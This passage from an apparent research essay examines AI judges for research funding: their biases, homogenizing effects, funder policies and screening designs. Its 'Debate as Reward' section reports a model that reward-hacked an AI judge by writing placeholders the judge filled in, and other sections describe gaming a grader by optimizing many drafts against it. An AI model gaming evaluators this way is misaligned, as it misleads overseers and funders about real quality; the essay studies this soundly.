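| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The model was best at noticing when a proposal didn't match the funding call, a flaw the team introduced by editing the call. It rarely objected to unclear writing and never to unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think models infer missing information from context instead of pointing out that it is missing.

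This reviewer gives applicants reason to follow the call closely but little reason to clarify a vague method. Human reviewers would create different incentives. Clarity accounted for 48% of the human comments analysed but only 27% of the AI comments, while the AI systems more often raised compliance issues such as data protection. The five models that Baig and colleagues examined on TASTE also seemed to overvalue how closely a proposal answered its question. However, the study with planted flaws used only one small model and six proposals, and it didn't measure how many of the flaws people would have caught.

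### Novelty that experts don't see

A judge that overrates claims of novelty gives applicants a reason to make them. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 recent computer-science papers. For each paper, they gave six models the earlier work it had built on and asked each model for five new questions. Two AI judges scored all the questions for novelty. For a sample of 50 papers, two experts also compared the paper's question with the best of the five from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each evaluator found less obvious.

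| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | The paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' figures exaggerate their preference for AI-written questions, because GPT-5.5 won whenever any of its five questions outscored the paper's single one. A judge that scored all six questions at random, with no ties, would have picked GPT-5.5 as the winner five times in six (83%). But both experts preferred the paper's question, even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts. The judges therefore gave high novelty scores to questions that the experts found more obvious than the paper's.

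The experts complained that many of the AI questions were narrow and looked like small changes to a single earlier paper. The judges detected this when the team asked directly, rating the paper's question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of cases, but they didn't seem to count narrowness against novelty. When a new prompt led Gemini to write broader questions, its average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. A model trained to score well with this judge might therefore produce narrower questions. Asking the judges about narrowness doesn't fully solve this, because their answers matched the first expert's novelty choices on 72% to 76% of the pairs but the second expert's on only 46% to 50%.

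AI judges can also mistake old ideas for new ones. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI evaluators on 50 ideas from papers released in 2025, with identifying details removed. Each evaluator rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. Searching the literature didn't reliably help. One evaluator found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still rated all of them as novel.

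AI judges may also favor proposals that are ambitious but vague. In Jiang's study, an AI judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposed game-theoretic framework for alignment among several AI agents. The proposal was too broad to match any later paper, though the lack of a match doesn't prove that the idea was bad.

High novelty scores won't always change which proposals win. On TASTE, the models' novelty ratings were only weakly related to which proposal they preferred overall. The risk is greater when the rubric scores novelty separately, as it would under AISI's criterion that a proposal be innovative.

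### A preference for AI-written text

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers on 32 one-page project plans. For each of eight physics projects, one researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a plan from the same title, background and goal. The team used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of the human plans so that mistakes wouldn't give them away. Four scientists and two AI reviewers then scored every plan from 1 to 5 without being told who had written it.

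The scientists gave the AI-written and human-written plans the same average score, 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written plans 4.5 and the human-written ones 3.6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 4.4 and 3.5. Neither AI reviewer favoured text from its own company's models. The gaps were largest, at more than a point, for clarity and resource planning.

The AI reviewers may have applied the rubric more literally than the scientists did. It asked for precise lists of tools and a discussion of risks, and the AI-written plans tended to include long tool lists and a standard step for handling risks. But the scientists used the same rubric and were less impressed by these plans. The AI reviewers also correctly identified whether each plan was AI-written, so correcting the grammar hadn't hidden the difference in style.

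An advantage of this size could decide which proposals get funded. Among plans by the same author, the AI reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of a little under 0.5, so the AI-written plans were ahead by about two standard deviations. Suppose half of 100 proposals were AI-written and had this advantage, but the two halves were equally good. If scores were normally distributed, nearly all of the ten highest-scoring proposals would be AI-written.

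Not every test finds this preference. Xin and colleagues had two experts choose the better idea in 50 pairs of one human and one AI idea. Eight general-purpose reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training, agreed with the experts on only 8% to 41% of the pairs. The citation-trained judge from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* agreed on 20%, but GPT-5.5 agreed on 79%. The human ideas came from conference papers, and a language model had probably rewritten them in the same template as the AI ideas, which would have removed some of the difference in style. The preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and on how the proposals are presented.

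A judge could also have leanings about safety research itself, for example against proposals that involve training a model to deceive.

### When applicants write for the judge

Once applicants suspect that AI-polished text scores well, they have a reason to polish their proposals. Some will be better at this than others, so their scores will rise by different amounts. These differences add to the error in the scores and can change the ranking.

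Suppose a funder has one grant for 100 proposals and picks the highest score, where

score = quality + error.

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, in units of one standard deviation of quality. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 units above the mean. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. By the formula for the gain from selection, the winner's quality is on average 2.51/√2, or about 1.77 units above the mean.

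If polished writing quadruples the variance of the error and leaves quality unchanged, the standard deviation of the scores rises to √5, or 2.24, and the winning score rises to about 5.6. The correlation between score and quality falls to 0.45, and the winner's quality falls to about 1.1. A funder who looked only at the scores would think this round was much stronger than the last, although the winner is more than a third worse.

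Applicants could also generate many drafts, score them with the same model the funder uses, and submit the one that scores highest. If the model's scoring errors are normally distributed, more drafts bring better quality as well as higher scores. But this can fail if the model makes rare, large errors. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains something that makes the model give full marks regardless of quality. An applicant who generates 100 drafts has about a 10% chance of producing such a draft, and one who generates 10,000 is almost certain to. The highest-scoring draft could then be no better than average.

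#### A model that left out the idea

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found an error of this kind. The model was trained to propose ideas for research questions taken from published papers. An AI judge compared each idea with the abstract of the original paper and gave a reward if the two matched. The model learned to write ideas that were too long or too vague. Sometimes it left out the idea and wrote a placeholder such as "the answer part". The judge would fill in the missing idea while reasoning, find that its own idea matched the paper, and give the reward.

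The team tried more than 50 prompts and built a judge in which two models debate the match and a third decides. Seven experts labelled 177 examples for testing. About 15% of the original judge's rewards had gone to ideas that didn't match, while the new judge made no such mistakes. But the examples came from the team's own training runs, and the team had used them to refine the judge. A model trained for longer against the new judge might still find new ways to exploit it.

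#### What experts thought of the result

Training against an AI judge can also produce real improvements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A copy of the original model graded each plan against ten requirements extracted from a published paper with the same goal. Then 25 machine-learning experts compared the plans the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training.

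The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. But they preferred its plans on feasibility only 36% of the time, because the plans had become more complicated. The grader hadn't discouraged the added complexity. As training went on, it rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as less efficient.

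After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising but no longer matched those of the stronger model. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues had experts judge the version from step 100, so the 70% result comes from before the scores diverged. A grant applicant has an incentive to keep revising a proposal as long as the AI judge's score rises, even if the proposal is no longer getting better.

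The judges in both experiments also had something like an answer key, taken from a finished paper. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model using a grader with only general guidelines, its plans met 21% of the requirements, compared with 30% when the grader also had the specific list. A funder's judge would have no finished paper to consult, so it would probably be easier to mislead. Applicants would usually get only one official verdict per round, but those who knew which model the funder used could test their proposals on it privately. This would create the pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which removes the mistakes a reviewer notices and leaves the rest.

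### Work that is hard to measure

Even if nobody games the judge, it can favour work with measurable results. For example, it might rate the first of these two alignment proposals higher. In the first, a team will train models on 10,000 known jailbreaks and expects to cut the success rate of attacks on two public benchmarks from 20% to 5% within six months. In the second, a researcher will spend a year working out what evidence could show that a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, and will produce a set of criteria and three case studies.

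Suppose an AI judge trained on benchmark results must choose between two projects. The first proposes a method for improving benchmark scores, and the second tests whether models behave differently on those benchmarks than in ordinary use. The judge's training data includes many methods like the first, so it may correctly predict that the method will work. The data includes nothing comparable to the second project, which promises no score. If the judge selects for likely benchmark gains, it will choose the first. Yet the second might show that models do behave differently in ordinary use, which would make the first project's result much less useful.

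Even an unbiased judge can favor proposals that are easy to assess. Suppose 50 of 100 proposals are easy to assess and 50 are hard, and true value has the same distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's estimates correlate with true value at 0.7 for the easy group and 0.2 for the hard group. If the judge gives its best estimate for each proposal, it will rate the hard-to-assess ones close to average because it can't tell which are excellent. Its estimates for them will have a standard deviation of only 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the others. Nearly all of the ten highest estimates will then belong to easy-to-assess proposals, although on average five of the ten best proposals are hard to assess.

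In a single round, the funder would be right to follow these estimates. The ten projects chosen this way would average 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.79 if the funder took the top five from each group. But the funder would make the same choice every round, so hard-to-assess work would get almost no money. The researcher with the second proposal might then add a benchmark for detecting test awareness and drop the question of when to trust such benchmarks. A judge that guesses boldly would have the opposite problem, because its errors would push some hard-to-assess proposals to the top by luck.

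An AI judge working from a general prompt may overrate anything that sounds new, but training it on citations or journal decisions won't necessarily help. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) found that novel papers tend to gain recognition late. These papers are less likely to be among the most cited over short periods, and they typically appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. A judge trained on recent citations or journal rankings might therefore learn to underrate novel work.

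### Human panels and the case for correction

Human panels also favor some kinds of proposals over others. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) ran a grant competition at a university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. Some caution about novelty may be justified, since unfamiliar ideas may fail more often, but a panel that always marks them down will encourage safe proposals. Human judges may also reward presentation, as the experts in the Hyve contests perhaps did.

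An AI judge's leanings are easier to study than a human panel's. Thorne and colleagues collected more than 7,000 reviews of damaged versions of the same six proposals. Human reviewers would have recognised the proposals after the first few versions, and few would have agreed to read so many.

Developers can also retrain a judge. Xin and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,670 pairs of ideas, using conference reviews, citations and synthetic examples. The better model matched the labels on 68% of the pairs labelled by conference reviews and 72% of those labelled by citations, compared with 63% and 61% for the best existing judges. On the 50 pairs of human and AI ideas, the two models agreed with the experts 98% and 100% of the time.

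Those last two scores are suspiciously high for a matter of taste. Some training pairs matched a human idea with an AI one, so the models may have learned to recognise human ideas. That would be enough for a near-perfect score if the experts almost always preferred the human idea. The team reports that simple shortcuts don't explain the models' performance, but a funder would still need to check that such a judge didn't mark down good ideas because an AI system had helped write them. Retraining did stop the judge of conceptual arguments from giving high marks to nearly worthless AI-written critiques, though an expert had rated each of those critiques.

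To correct an AI judge's bias, someone has to suspect that particular bias and have a trustworthy standard for testing it. Testing how the judge scores a vague method is fairly easy, because the tester knows which details they removed. It is much harder to test whether the judge scored the importance of the proposal on test awareness correctly, because a tester can't add a known amount of importance and see whether the score goes up, and the experts who might label its importance often disagree.

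## Whether shared AI judges make research more alike

If many funders relied on the same AI judge, it could do harm by making research less varied (homogenization), even if it were more accurate than any human panel and average quality held up. Researchers who use the same language models may write similar proposals, and funders who use the same judge may choose the same proposals from a varied pool. Judges built on different models may still make the same mistakes, so switching to another judge would protect a field less than it seems to.

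Suppose three funders consider the same 100 excellent proposals, and each has a 40% chance of rejecting any given one. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same proposal 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so about 94 of the 100 get funded. If they all rely on one judge, they make the same errors, and only about 60 get funded. No single funder would notice the difference, because each still funds 60% of the excellent proposals it sees, and the average quality of its grants can be the same.

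The 60 successful proposals would each get three offers, so the outcome depends heavily on what funders do with the surplus. The moderate judge from the arithmetic of selection, whose scores correlate with true value at 0.5, ranks the best of 100 proposals in its top ten about half the time and in its top thirty about 79% of the time. Three funders with ten grants each would therefore be much more likely to fund the best proposal if they divided the top thirty among themselves than if they all backed the same ten. If each funder instead backed the top ten of its own independent judge of the same accuracy, at least one would fund the best proposal about 85% of the time.

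### A better ranking that leaves both funders worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when decision-makers do move down the list. In its main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A candidate is worth the same to both firms and accepts any offer.

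They prove that, under two conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires second from a shared list gets the second candidate, but with its own list it can often hire its first choice. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm chose less accurately, because a stronger candidate is then more likely to be left. A firm that adopts the algorithm therefore leaves its rival with weaker candidates, and has no reason to consider that harm.

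The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose two funders, each with one grant to give, consider three proposals, one excellent and two worthless. Each funder's own panel ranks the excellent proposal first 57% of the time, and an AI judge does so 60% of the time. The table uses the Mallows model, a standard model that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.

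| Who ranks the proposals | Funder A funds the excellent one | Funder B funds it | Either funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own panels | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| A uses the AI judge, B its panel | 46.2% | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Both use the AI judge | 43.7% | 43.7% | 87.4% |

Funder A gains by switching to the AI judge. Funder B then does slightly better by switching too, but when both use the AI judge, they get the worst of the three results. The best result comes when one funder uses the AI judge and the other keeps its panel.

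These differences are small, as are most in the original paper. In one example with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the total value by sharing the algorithm. In another, three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and one kind of error, copying a competitor's ranking is better than using an equally accurate independent one. A shared algorithm is also better if it is accurate enough. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases where the loss is severe, and they have no general limit on its size. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives such a limit for a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for the original model.

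Some of the model's assumptions suit research funding. Most projects need only one grant, so a funded proposal leaves the pool, and funders that decide separately compete for the best proposals. Others fit badly. A funder that makes 60 grants goes far down its list, so it is less likely to miss an excellent proposal. Funders have different priorities, so a proposal isn't worth the same to all of them. Human panels also don't make fully independent errors.

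The model also covers only a single round with a fixed pool of proposals, which is probably its most important limitation. The small losses in these examples don't include the damage that builds up if researchers stop proposing work that every funder undervalues.

### Different models, similar mistakes

An obvious remedy is for each funder to use a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much this would help. It uses multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

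Those baselines are too low for a fair comparison, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also choose the same ones. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as one might expect. More worryingly, so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. Models seem to make fewer errors as they improve, but more of those errors are the same across models.

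Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, a task closer to judging proposals. They subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating and found that these differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. This correlation overstates how much the models share errors, because if the human misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to have made the same mistake.

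Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the usual formula is

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

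If errors on research proposals were also correlated at 0.39, three funders using three different models would all miss the excellent proposal in the opening example roughly 19% of the time. They would all miss it 40% of the time if they shared one model, and 6.4% of the time if the three models' errors were independent.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since some applicants may have been unsuitable.

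They then simulated firms that kept making offers until they had filled their posts. Among the arrangements that used AI, sharing a single model was the worst at getting the strongest applicants hired, and using the latest models from five companies was the best. These latest models made more similar errors than a random selection of older and newer ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. A funder that picked a clearly weaker judge just to be different could therefore make its selections worse.

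AI reviewers may also raise a narrower range of points. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) draws on 75,800 reviews of ICLR submissions (21% of the reviews were AI-generated) and on new AI reviews of 60 of the submissions. It reports that AI reviewers offer less diverse perspectives than human reviewers. Similar comments don't have to lead to the same choices, but a funder can't count on several AI reviewers to catch what the others miss.

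### How alike AI-written ideas are

Even a varied set of judges can't select varied projects if the proposals are all alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are related. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

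In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two metaphors about time share a subject and a format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence, compared with about 61% of all pairs from the same model. The models do seem to repeat ideas, but less than the original figures imply.

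It is not known whether language models repeat ideas more than people do. In the new sample, 80.5% of the models' 750 metaphors compared time to a river, but that is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also found that telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the answers much more varied by the embedding measures and made the most common idea less dominant. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, though.

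Researchers who use AI to draft proposals usually supply a question, earlier results and personal interests, which should make their drafts differ more than metaphors written from a one-line instruction. The risk of similar research is greater if AI agents choose the directions themselves. Chen and colleagues gave agents different starting ideas, but the agents soon lost that variety.

### Narrower topics in AI-assisted science

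The largest study of AI and the variety of research appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding and measured how much ground a batch of papers covered:

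knowledge extent = distance from the centre of the batch to its furthest paper.

Batches of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other batches, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were also less likely to cite one another, which suggests that AI-assisted work attracts many separate follow-up papers but less of the exchange typical of a new field. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, so each had good reason to use it even if the range of topics they covered together narrowed.

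AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the comparison doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by 4.63%. Papers that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which may place them closer together even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI used was conventional machine learning, not language models.

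The study is also about a different use of AI, so its finding doesn't predict what an AI judge would do. The scientists chose their own topics, and the team's best explanation for the narrowing was that AI tools work where data are plentiful. An AI judge doesn't need plentiful data on a proposal's subject. It could narrow a field by always preferring one kind of work, but a funder could also instruct it to look for neglected topics.

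Citations are one likely link between shared AI judges and more similar research. AI-assisted papers received about twice as many citations per year as other papers, so a judge trained on citations might learn to prefer them. It would then steer money towards data-rich topics that researchers already favoured for other reasons.

No study appears to have measured whether selection by AI makes alignment research more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026) uses the kind of data such a study would need, covering every proposal, including rejected ones, that two large universities sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation from 2021 to 2025. But it examines how using AI to write proposals, rather than to judge them, relates to the positioning of their ideas and their success. To isolate the effect of an AI judge, someone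 would have to compare its choices with those of human panels on the same pool of proposals, then follow what researchers proposed in later rounds.

### Human reviewers share blind spots too

The opening example assumes independent judges, but human panels aren't fully independent because reviewers in one field share its training and fashions. Bowkis and colleagues also count shared human biases as a source of correlated error. If the errors of three human panels were correlated at 0.3, they would all miss the excellent proposal about 16% of the time. This would reduce the disadvantage of a shared AI judge, and one that missed fewer than 16% of excellent proposals would do better than the three panels.

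Grant reviewers, however, disagree so much that their choices vary widely. Two panels of three typical Norwegian reviewers would share only about three of their ten picks. If a funder averaged sixteen runs of the same AI judge, as in the earlier illustration, and then repeated the process, the two lists of ten would share about eight. Much of the variety in human panels' choices comes from luck, since an unusual proposal may succeed only because it reached a sympathetic reviewer. But this luck gives unusual proposals a new chance with each submission, and a shared judge would remove most of those chances.

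A small field may have so little variety among its funders that a shared AI judge could not reduce it much. The Alignment Project, for example, already uses one selection process to allocate money from several sources. If its partners adopted an AI judge for this joint fund, the number of separate decisions would stay the same.

Even if only one fund uses an AI judge, the research it supports could become less varied. When a fund sends its applications to many reviewers, one who is sceptical of theoretical work affects only the few proposals that person reads. If a single AI judge with the same leaning replaced those reviewers, it would apply that leaning to every theoretical proposal in every round until someone corrected it.

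### One judge for each reviewer

A funder could try to preserve the differences between its reviewers by fitting a separate AI judge to each one. Averaging their ratings would hide these differences, and AI judges seem to handle contested cases poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that AI judges' scores tracked the average rating less well where the raters disagreed. Part of that drop is expected because an average is a less stable target when the ratings are spread out.

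*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared individual and pooled judges on 307 AI-generated product ideas, each based on a patent. Experts had given the ideas 3,109 scores on six criteria, and their exact scores often agreed no better than chance. To predict an expert's score, the individual judge saw up to nine of that expert's scores for other ideas, while the pooled judge saw the same number of scores from other experts. The table shows the share of ideas in each expert's top half that the judge also placed in its top half. Guessing would give about 50%.

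| Criterion | Pooled judge | Individual judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| User need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

The individual judges did much better on technical validity and market size, and much worse on innovativeness. The experts agreed most consistently on innovativeness, so other people's scores were probably a good guide there.

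It is less clear what the individual judges had learned. One idea was to use a patented system for customising software in electronic medical records. The expert and the individual judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the pooled judge gave it 4. Hirota and colleagues note that the two judges described the idea in much the same way and differed only in how much novelty they required for a high score. With a scoring habit like this, one judge could mark every idea two points lower than another and still rank them identically, so a funder who consulted both would get no extra variety.

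Harshness alone can't explain the table, because an expert's top half stays the same however harshly that expert scores. The gains on technical validity and market size therefore suggest that individual judges captured some real differences in what experts valued. As further evidence, Hirota and colleagues report that experts who agreed more with each other had individual judges whose written reasons were more alike, with a correlation of 0.31. That similarity may come from the scores alone, because the judges were given the experts' scores but not their reasons, and two judges that give an idea the same low score will tend to write similar criticisms of it, whatever the experts were thinking.

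Real disagreement between researchers isn't always worth preserving. Baig and colleagues recorded disagreements about AI safety proposals, some of which arose because a researcher had misread the proposal. A researcher's scores don't show which differences come from misreadings and which from priorities, so a judge fitted to them may learn to copy both. It may also learn only crude rules, as models often seemed to on TASTE. If a funder builds ten individual judges on the same model, they will also all miss whatever that model misses.

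## Ways to use an AI judge in a funding round

Funders in many fields are now deciding how much reviewing to give to AI, mainly because they are receiving more applications. *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 12 funders received an average of 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. AI-assisted writing is probably only part of the reason. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) also cites tighter budgets in Britain, which leave researchers competing for fewer grants.

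### What funders allow

Most public rules restrict reviewers' use of AI more than the funder's own use. NIH has barred its reviewers since 2023 from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bases the ban on confidentiality, because a reviewer would have to paste details of the application into an AI tool without knowing where they might end up. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the ban and limits how many applications one investigator can submit.

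These limits haven't solved the problem of volume. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round. In response, most panels will discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half. They will vote the others into a middle third, which NIH can still fund, and a "not competitive" bottom third.

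UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, lets reviewers use generative AI only to polish the language of a review, under its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which UKRI and other British funders revised in June 2026, rules out using generative AI to make funding decisions but lets funders process applications in tools they have checked for security. Similarly, ARPA-H, an American health research agency, will use language models to summarise submissions to one programme, while people do all the evaluating, according to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*.

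In October 2026, UKRI announced a trial in which AI will assess past applications so that staff can compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. This puts no applicant at risk, but it tests only whether the AI agrees with people's past judgments.

CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, had already gone much further. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that CRANE used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them. Academics protested, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review, which cancelled out any reading time the tool had saved.

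*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI scores compare with reviewers' scores for British grants. Yusuf tested six open models on 2,267 applications to two of UKRI's research councils. A funder can run open models on its own computers, which removes much of the confidentiality problem. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with members of the panel, the next stage of the process, was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between two panel members. Yusuf suggests using such scores to find the weakest proposals or to replace one reviewer, but not to replace the panel. Larger and newer models may do better.

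### An AI screen in regular use

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, has used AI to screen applications for its health research grants since 2023. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) describes the process. Three small language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, sort each new proposal into a top, middle or bottom class. If all three put it in the bottom class, two experienced evaluators look at it, and either can send it on to full review. Requiring all three models to agree protects applicants less than it might, because two of them are versions of the same model.

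The Foundation first ran the system in secret alongside its normal 2022 round. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals and the evaluators kept 30 of those, so the system would have removed 86. One of those 86 won funding in the normal process. At the programme's usual success rate of about 5%, removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about four funded projects, so the screen did somewhat better than chance.

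The human check worked less well. In the first year, the evaluators sent 30 flagged proposals back for full review, and none reached the interviews. In 2023, when the system was used for real, they sent back 35 of 98 flagged proposals, and one reached the interviews but wasn't funded. So none of the 65 proposals they sent back over the two years won a grant. They also voted to discard two projects that were later funded. One was the only flagged proposal that won a grant, and the other was among the few unflagged proposals they saw. Both looked very different from what normally succeeds in the programme.

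Some evaluators doubted that the system was worth the effort. In 2023 the Foundation used 196 quick checks to remove 63 proposals. If each of those proposals would otherwise have had three full reviews, the Foundation avoided 189. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that a quick check takes far less effort than a full review, and that a larger programme would save more.

The Foundation still uses the system, but cautiously. According to “la Caixa” Foundation's *Results of the Call*, it removed 78 of 800 proposals in 2026, about a tenth, whereas CRANE had rejected half. But a wrongful rejection now does more harm to the applicant, because under the rules in “la Caixa” Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026), someone whose proposal fails at this stage can't lead another one the following year.

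### Four designs for the same round

Suppose an alignment fund has 100 proposals and ten grants. It could let an AI judge pick the ten. It could instead have the judge remove the weakest 50, then choose from the rest by human review or by lottery. It could also use three different judges, give eight grants to the proposals with the best average scores, and reserve two for proposals on which the judges disagree.

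The table uses the weak and moderate judges from the arithmetic of selection, whose scores correlate with true value at 0.2 and 0.5. It assumes that people are as accurate as the judge and make independent errors, and that the three judges' errors correlate at 0.39, the figure from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It counts the two disputed proposals as average. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the pool's mean.

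| Design | Proposals people read | Quality, weak judge | Quality, moderate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 100 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| AI ranking alone | 0 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| AI removes 50, people choose | 50 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| AI removes 50, lottery | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Three judges, two places for disputed proposals | about 10 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

#### AI ranking alone

This design needs a judge that is accurate at the very top of the pool, where the evidence is weakest. It takes only computing time, and on average it does as well as an equally accurate panel that reads everything. The likely failure is a blind spot that repeats every round, with nobody reading the proposals it affects. Applicants will also learn to write for the judge, and CRANE's experience suggests they will object to it.

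It suits small, reversible decisions, such as which cheap experiments to run first.

#### AI removal, then people

Here the judge only has to recognise weak proposals. With three human reviewers per proposal, the fund needs 150 reviews instead of 300. In the table, it also gets better projects, because the reviewers' errors differ from the judge's. Much of this advantage disappears if the reviewers make the same errors as the judge.

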